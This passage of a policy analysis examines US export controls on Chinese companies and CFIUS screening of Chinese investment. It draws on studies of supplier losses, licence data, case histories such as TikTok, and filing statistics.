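Crosignani, Han and colleagues tested the cost to American companies more systematically in *Securing Technological Leadership* (2024). They matched the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List or two related lists with records of who supplied them. They then compared the affected American suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a customer's listing to three years after.

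The affected companies' revenue fell by 8.6 percent relative to the comparison group, and employment by 6.6 percent. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Share prices fell by about 2.5 percent in the weeks around a listing, or $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all 156 in that part of the study. The $130 billion is an estimated loss of market value, not of annual sales, and mainly reflects investors' expectations of lower profits.

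The results support the first half of industry's argument, that controls reduce revenue. They do not settle the second half, because Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending. Investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly, which suggests that companies cut jobs before long-term projects, but research spending may have followed a different pattern.

Suppliers also withdrew from Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted. They ended 50 to 75 percent more of these relationships than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have, and formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new ones with Chinese customers. The economists thought suppliers feared future controls or worried that an unlisted buyer would pass goods to a listed one. Some companies were thus already acting on a version of the presumption of diversion, and listing one buyer affected far more than the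 sales to that buyer.

Listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Suppliers outside the United States earned more after their Chinese customers were listed. This is good evidence of substitution, but counting suppliers does not show whether the replacements were as good.

Losses to American companies also do not show whether the country as a whole gained. Crosignani and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could raise American welfare. Crosignani and colleagues measure the costs but do not estimate the value of keeping technology from the Chinese military.

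### What the licence figures mean

BIS still approved sales to Huawei after listing it. Between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers, worth more than $61 billion, and 188 for SMIC's, worth nearly $42 billion. It approved about 70 percent of the applications for Huawei and 90 percent of those for SMIC, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). McCaul had obtained the data from the Commerce Department, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to release it.

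An approved value is the most that a supplier may ship under a licence, usually over four years. The supplier may ship less, or nothing, if the customer changes its plans or cannot obtain other parts it needs. SMIC, for example, had revenue of about $3.9 billion in 2020, so it could hardly have bought the approved $42 billion worth of goods in the near future. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Restrictions on Huawei Technologies* refers to over $60 billion in "transactions" that the two administrations allowed, which readers could easily mistake for completed sales.

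BIS warned that the figures could mislead because they came from "an arbitrary snapshot in time", according to the law firm Barnes Richardson (2021). Asia Times (2021) reported that BIS also said it had issued the licences under a policy that the Trump administration developed and the Biden administration continued. The period covers the last ten weeks of Trump's presidency and the first three months of Biden's, so neither party can blame the other for all the approvals.

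The approvals show that a presumption of denial was less strict than it sounds. Besides allowing older 4G chips, BIS later approved chips for screens in cars. When BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, it applied the presumption only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. That wording excluded machines that could also make older chips, even though SMIC might use them to make advanced ones.

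According to later data from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, BIS approved more than $23 billion in licences for listed Chinese companies and denied only 8 percent of applications. The denial rate leaves out companies that did not apply because they expected a refusal, and BIS can also return an application without approving or denying it. McCaul's committee nevertheless proposed limiting the agency's discretion by defining a presumption of denial so that BIS would refuse in "essentially every instance", in the words of Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach*. H.R. 7151 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) would have written the presumption into law for newly listed companies, with exceptions.

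### How far policy moved

BIS never automatically added companies on the Pentagon's list to the Entity List. By the end of 2019, it had already listed at least four of the 20 companies that the Pentagon named in June 2020: Huawei, the camera maker Hikvision, the computer maker Sugon and the nuclear group CGN. It added the server maker Inspur in March 2023. For several state-owned arms groups, BIS listed individual institutes and subsidiaries instead of the parent company, so counting only parent companies understates the reach of the controls. In June 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) advised that being on the Pentagon's current list still did not by itself restrict exports, although BIS had treated an earlier version as a warning sign that exporters should investigate.

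The Pentagon expanded its list that month, and China retaliated. It put American companies on its own export control list, cutting them off from Chinese dual-use goods unless Beijing makes an exception, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Automatic Entity List restrictions would have given China a stronger reason to retaliate this way.

On surveillance, BIS announced in October 2020 that it would consider human rights when reviewing most licence applications. In July 2024 it proposed controls on exports to foreign police and security agencies and on some facial recognition systems. Licensing alone may not be enough. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, BIS had earlier failed twice to stop DNA equipment made by the American company Thermo Fisher from being used in Xinjiang. The equipment has many ordinary medical and scientific uses.

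The biggest change came in October 2022, when BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the whole of China. Selling these products to a Chinese university or internet company requires a licence even if BIS has no specific concern about the buyer. The rules resemble the presumption of diversion but cover only a small group of powerful products. McCaul's committee attributed the controls on advanced chips and supercomputers to the discovery of American technology in China's hypersonic weapons programme, and did not credit the task force. BIS loosened the policy in January 2026, when it agreed to consider, case by case, sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading AI chip.

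In September 2025, BIS also tried to close a gap in the Entity List, which by then had more than 3,400 entries, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks. Until then, BIS had to add affiliates by name, as it had with Huawei's, so new subsidiaries could often escape the restrictions. The new Affiliates Rule automatically extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. The 2020 task force had not recommended a 50 percent rule, but McCaul's later review had. The rule would not have covered Honor after its sale, because Huawei no longer owned it.

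The Affiliates Rule was in effect for about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 under a trade truce with China. In return, China suspended new controls on rare earths. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. Exporters must therefore keep preparing for a rule that may return in January or be used in trade negotiations again. A president can thus trade away restrictions that the task force had presented as a matter of national security.

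A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips can rent access to them in a data centre in another country. The latest rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 15 November 2026, is meant to bring controls on such remote access closer to those on physical shipments. The task force had not proposed this, and its 2020 recommendations on named companies would have covered only some of the companies that rent chips this way.

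### Weighing the delay against the cost

The Commerce Department could resolve part of the dispute by publishing an itemised list of what suppliers shipped under the Huawei and SMIC licences. Large shipments of advanced equipment would support McCaul's complaint about weak enforcement. If most of the trade was in older phone chips and car parts, BIS's approvals would look much more reasonable.

Measuring the delay to China would require figures on how many advanced chips SMIC produces, how many of them work and which foreign machines it uses. Researchers could then compare progress in restricted products with progress in similar products that Chinese companies could still import. If Chinese suppliers advanced equally fast in both, the controls probably did not cause the substitution. On the American side, repeating the Crosignani comparison with research spending would be the most useful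 addition, to see whether lost sales led to less innovation.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended creating a group of officials from five departments and the intelligence agencies to assess how well existing controls work, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. The group could use confidential shipment data and intelligence about the Chinese military that outside economists cannot see. It would still have to judge the value of delaying Chinese chipmaking by several years. On the public evidence, controls on a few hard-to-replace products are more likely to be worth their cost than a presumption against every Chinese buyer, because China would take longer to develop substitutes and the controls would block fewer harmless sales.

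## Screening Chinese investment in American companies

Export controls limit what a Chinese buyer can get from an American company, but blocking the purchase of the company itself is the job of CFIUS. The China Task Force saw Chinese acquisitions as part of a decades-long Communist Party strategy to control critical technologies and made five proposals in response.

Most of the proposals on investment screening concerned money and administration. The task force wanted Congress to fund CFIUS fully, partly so that the Treasury could help allies set up their own screening. It also wanted the Pentagon and the other member agencies to work out how many staff they needed, and Congress and the administration to check regularly whether CFIUS was keeping up with Chinese methods. The case for steady funding later grew stronger, as CFIUS said in its annual report for 2025 that lapses in government funding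 had suspended the deadlines for its cases for more than 120 days in total. Work with allies continued, and American negotiators secured promises on investment security in trade agreements for the first time.

The two remaining proposals were more contentious. One would create a CFIUS "blacklist" of China and other countries whose investments would get closer scrutiny. The other would have the United States treat Chinese investment as China treats American investment.

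### StayNTouch and TikTok

The task force gave two examples of Chinese deals that had failed a security review. One was Beijing Shiji's 2018 purchase of StayNTouch, which makes software that hotels use to check in guests and manage rooms. In March 2020, President Trump ordered Shiji to sell StayNTouch and not to access guests' data. Shiji sold the company that year.

The TikTok case took much longer to resolve. In August 2020 Trump ordered its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to divest the app's American business. ByteDance went to court, and the Biden administration negotiated instead of enforcing the order. In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning the app unless ByteDance gave up control, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Trump, back in office, repeatedly postponed the ban. In January 2026 ByteDance put American users' data and the moderation of their videos under a joint venture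 led by Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of the venture to stay within the 2024 law's limit for owners from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

Congress thus ended the TikTok dispute with a rule based on the owner's country, after case-by-case review had stalled. But CFIUS had identified the risk in 2020, and the delay came from the failure to enforce the presidential order. The Justice Department has since sued to enforce an order of this kind for the first time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order*.

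### What the law allows a blacklist to do

The task force based its blacklist on section 721(a)(4)(E) of the Defense Production Act. As codified, this clause requires CFIUS to write criteria that "limit the application" of two of its powers to "certain categories of foreign persons". FIRRMA added these powers, which cover property near sensitive sites and non-controlling stakes in sensitive businesses. The criteria must take account of an investor's ties to a foreign country and whether those ties may affect American security.

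The clause therefore lets CFIUS decide which investors to exempt from the new powers. It does not require CFIUS to scrutinize any investor more closely, and it does not apply to takeovers, which CFIUS can review whatever the buyer's nationality. A blacklist under this clause would not have affected the StayNTouch or TikTok cases, because both involved takeovers. Shiji had bought StayNTouch outright, and the TikTok order concerned ByteDance's takeover of Musical.ly, a Shanghai company whose video app had many American users. ByteDance merged Musical.ly into TikTok.

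Congress had already argued about such a list in 2018. Hanke, who had helped draft FIRRMA, described the dispute in Arent Fox's *CFIUS 2.0*. The Senate's original bill would have let CFIUS exempt investors from trusted allies. A rival House bill would have confined the new powers to "countries of concern", including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Treasury strongly opposed the House version, and negotiators settled on wording that Hanke called "highly vague" by design.

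A blacklist like the one in the House bill would probably be lawful, but it would do the opposite of what the task force wanted. Suppose a Chinese fund and a Singaporean fund each buy 8 percent of an American company that makes controlled drone software, and each takes a seat on the board. CFIUS can now review both investments, but under the House approach it could review only the Chinese one. The Chinese fund would face no more scrutiny than it does now, and it would have a new reason to invest through a partner in Singapore.

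The Treasury Department exempted allies instead. Its *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) named Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, citing their intelligence-sharing and defence-industry ties with the United States. New Zealand joined them in 2022. The exemption does not cover takeovers, and a company registered in one of these countries does not qualify automatically. For example, no more than a quarter of its board may come from countries outside the group, and qualifying owners must hold at least 80 percent of a private company.

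To stay on the list of exempt countries after two years, a country had to show that its own screening of foreign investment was adequate. Unlike a blacklist, the exemption therefore gives allies a reason to build the screening systems the task force wanted.

Another part of section 721 would be a better legal basis for heightened scrutiny. It already lets CFIUS consider a country's relations with the United States, its record on weapons proliferation, the risk that it will divert technology to military use, and "such other factors" as CFIUS or the president thinks appropriate. CFIUS could use this to publish a list of countries of concern, but the list would add little to what its reviewers can already do.

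### Whether the investor's country is evidence of risk

Supporters of sorting investors by country argue that reviewers learn little from a Chinese investor's own intentions, because the state can direct the investor later. They also want CFIUS to focus on the riskiest deals. ITIF's *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) argues that the law treats all nations alike and wastes effort on low-risk deals. That overstates the problem, since the Treasury has exempted some allied investors since 2020, but the exemption still leaves out most allies.

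The argument against a formal list of countries is that reviewers can consider the investor's country along with everything else and reach the same result without deterring as many harmless investments. Most foreign investment does no harm, and the traditional American policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020), has been to welcome it unless security concerns outweigh the benefits. A formal list could deter a Chinese buyer of a furniture factory as much as a buyer of a chip designer. It could also miss Chinese money that arrives through another country.

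The disagreement depends partly on how many deals CFIUS has time to examine. Suppose 10 of 100 Chinese deals are dangerous, as are 10 of 1,000 deals from allies. If reviewers can examine only 100 deals, they will find 10 dangerous ones if they choose the Chinese deals and about two if they choose at random. If they can examine all 1,100, sorting by country first gains them little, and a rule that approved allied deals without review would miss half of the dangerous ones.

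CFIUS examines every deal that companies file, about 350 a year, so a blacklist would add little to those reviews. It has much less capacity to examine deals that companies do not file. Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that CFIUS identified thousands of potential unfiled deals in 2025, investigated 90 and asked for a filing in nine. In one unfiled deal, Suirui International, a Hong Kong company, bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video display equipment, without a review. About five years later, in July 2025, Trump ordered Suirui to sell it.

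The most useful country-specific rule would therefore require Chinese investors to file with CFIUS, at least when they buy into sensitive businesses. Filing is already mandatory for some deals involving critical technologies and for some in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. A broader requirement would bring in more of the deals that CFIUS now has to find for itself, and CFIUS would still decide each case on the evidence.

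Heightened scrutiny of Chinese buyers does not help with deals that CFIUS cannot review. When the Chinese company Fufeng bought land near Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota, CFIUS concluded that it had no power to review the purchase. In response to cases like this, a House committee on China proposed in December 2023 to expand CFIUS's list of sensitive sites, according to Mondaq's *House Select Committee on the CCP Releases Report Proposing Changes to CFIUS*.

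### Reciprocity and the narrow focus of CFIUS

The task force reasonably complained that China restricted or prohibited foreign investment in at least 40 industries. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, ran at least two cloud computing centres in the United States, while Amazon and Microsoft could not get licences to run their own in China. If China kept its market closed, the task force wanted the United States and its trading partners to "enforce reciprocal treatment". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's Recommendations* had earlier suggested doing this sector by sector.

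The task force also praised CFIUS for its "narrow focus on resolving national security risks" and credited that focus for the committee's bipartisan support. That focus conflicts with reciprocity if CFIUS has to enforce it. Suppose a Chinese company wants to buy an American film studio. China does not let foreigners own film production companies, so a reciprocity rule would block the sale, but CFIUS would have to clear it unless it found a security risk. FIRRMA states that CFIUS "should not consider issues of national interest absent a national security nexus".

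The task force did not say who should enforce reciprocity, so Congress could avoid the conflict by putting it in a separate trade law. Separating reciprocity from security restrictions would also make both more credible. A reciprocity rule works only if the United States is willing to lift it when China opens its market, but a security restriction that could be lifted in exchange for market access looks like a bargaining chip, as the Affiliates Rule did when the United States suspended it for a trade truce.

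Case-by-case review can also become political. In January 2025, President Biden blocked Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel, although the company is from Japan, a close ally. Trump ordered a new review, and the government's assessment of the risk changed within six months. The sale went ahead that June under conditions that included a special share giving the government a veto over some company decisions. In a law journal note, Takiguchi (2026) argues that aggressive use of CFIUS's powers has made foreign investors less certain of their position.

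### What the filings show

Companies can send CFIUS a full notice of a deal or a short declaration. Chinese investors mostly file notices.

| Year | All notices | Notices from Chinese investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 231 | 25 |
| 2020 | 187 | 17 |
| 2021 | 272 | 44 |
| 2022 | 286 | 36 |
| 2023 | 233 | 33 |
| 2024 | 209 | 26 |
| 2025 | 207 | 33 |

Chinese deals made up more than a quarter of CFIUS reviews between 2015 and 2017, according to Winston & Strawn's *Congress Seeks Oversight of CFIUS Reviews to Curb China National Security Threat*. Since 2019 they have made up at most about a sixth of notices. Tougher screening may have deterred some buyers, but Beijing had also restricted money leaving China, and some investors may have stopped filing. The earliest figures are not fully comparable because CFIUS now counts Hong Kong investors as Chinese under a July 2020 order.

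The table also counts a deal again each time the parties withdraw and refile it. Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, but CFIUS names Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada as the leading sources of distinct deals. Canadian investors made 24 filings of both kinds that year, so the 38 Chinese filings can have covered no more than 24 distinct deals, and at least 14 must have been repeats. Mondaq's *CFIUS Trends, Tactics, and Transformations from the 2024 Annual Report* likewise found that China did not rank first in 2024 once refilings were removed.

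A repeat filing usually means that CFIUS has found a problem with the deal. CFIUS says that most withdrawals in 2025 came after it had told the parties that their deal posed a security risk, and A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* infers that many of the refiled cases involved Chinese investors. Of the nine presidential decisions on cases filed between 2016 and 2025, seven concerned buyers with Chinese owners or backers. The other two concerned Nippon Steel and Broadcom, a chip company then based in Singapore.

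These figures support the claim that Chinese deals carry more risk on average, or at least that American officials think so. They also show that officials acted on that view without a blacklist. They do not measure how many dangerous deals CFIUS cleared or never saw, which was the task force's concern.

### The America First Investment Policy

Trump came closest to the task force's blacklist in February 2025. The White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025) names China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a foreign adversary along with Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government in Venezuela. It tells officials to use CFIUS and other legal powers to keep investors tied to China out of technology, critical infrastructure, healthcare, agriculture, energy and other strategic sectors. It also argues that China should not be able to take over America's critical infrastructure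 because China does not let American companies take over its own.

The policy has limits. It welcomes passive investment from every country, meaning small stakes without a vote, a board seat or access to technical secrets. It is a presidential memorandum, so it relies on agencies to write the rules. In its report for 2025, CFIUS still says it considers each transaction "on a case-by-case basis".

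The policy promises investors from allied countries a fast track if they avoid partnering with America's adversaries. An Emirati fund might have to choose between a Chinese partner and quicker US approval. In *Trump's America First Investment Policy* (2025), Debevoise expected that some firms might cut back their Chinese investments to qualify. Judging investors by their links to China makes more sense than judging them only by where they are registered, because the White House says that Chinese money often arrives through third countries.

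The Treasury began testing the fast track in 2025 with its Known Investor pilot, which collects information from investors before they propose a deal. Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026) found that results for 2025 were broadly in line with earlier years, and that investors in the pilot got neither an easier security test nor a guarantee of approval.

### American money in China

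The task force mostly left American investment in China for further study, asking Congress to keep examining whether it was harming national security and whether the government needed new powers. Biden created such powers in August 2023 with an order on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury's proposed rule, summarised in Paul, Weiss' *Treasury Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Restrict U.S. Outbound Investment*, required investors to report some deals and banned others. The final version took effect in January 2025. The America First policy ordered a review of whether to extend the restrictions to fields such as biotechnology and aerospace, and to money from pension funds and university endowments. In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law and widened it. The rules target deals by country, but only in listed technologies, so they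 don't affect most American investment in China.

### Testing whether country rules add security

CFIUS could begin by publishing the outcomes of distinct deals by country and type of business. If Chinese purchases of chip companies needed security conditions far more often than Japanese purchases of similar companies, reviewers would have evidence that the investor's country matters as well as the technology. The comparison would still partly reflect reviewers' assumptions, since officials who expect trouble from Chinese buyers will look harder for it.

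For a stronger test, intelligence agencies could take a random sample of Chinese investments that CFIUS cleared or that nobody filed, along with a matching sample from other countries, and check several years later whether technology or personal data had leaked. If the Chinese deals had caused much more harm, a country rule would have prevented some of it. If the rates were similar, the rule would mainly have blocked harmless investments. The Treasury could run the same check on investors from the countries it has exempted since 2020, to find out whether the exemptions have been safe.
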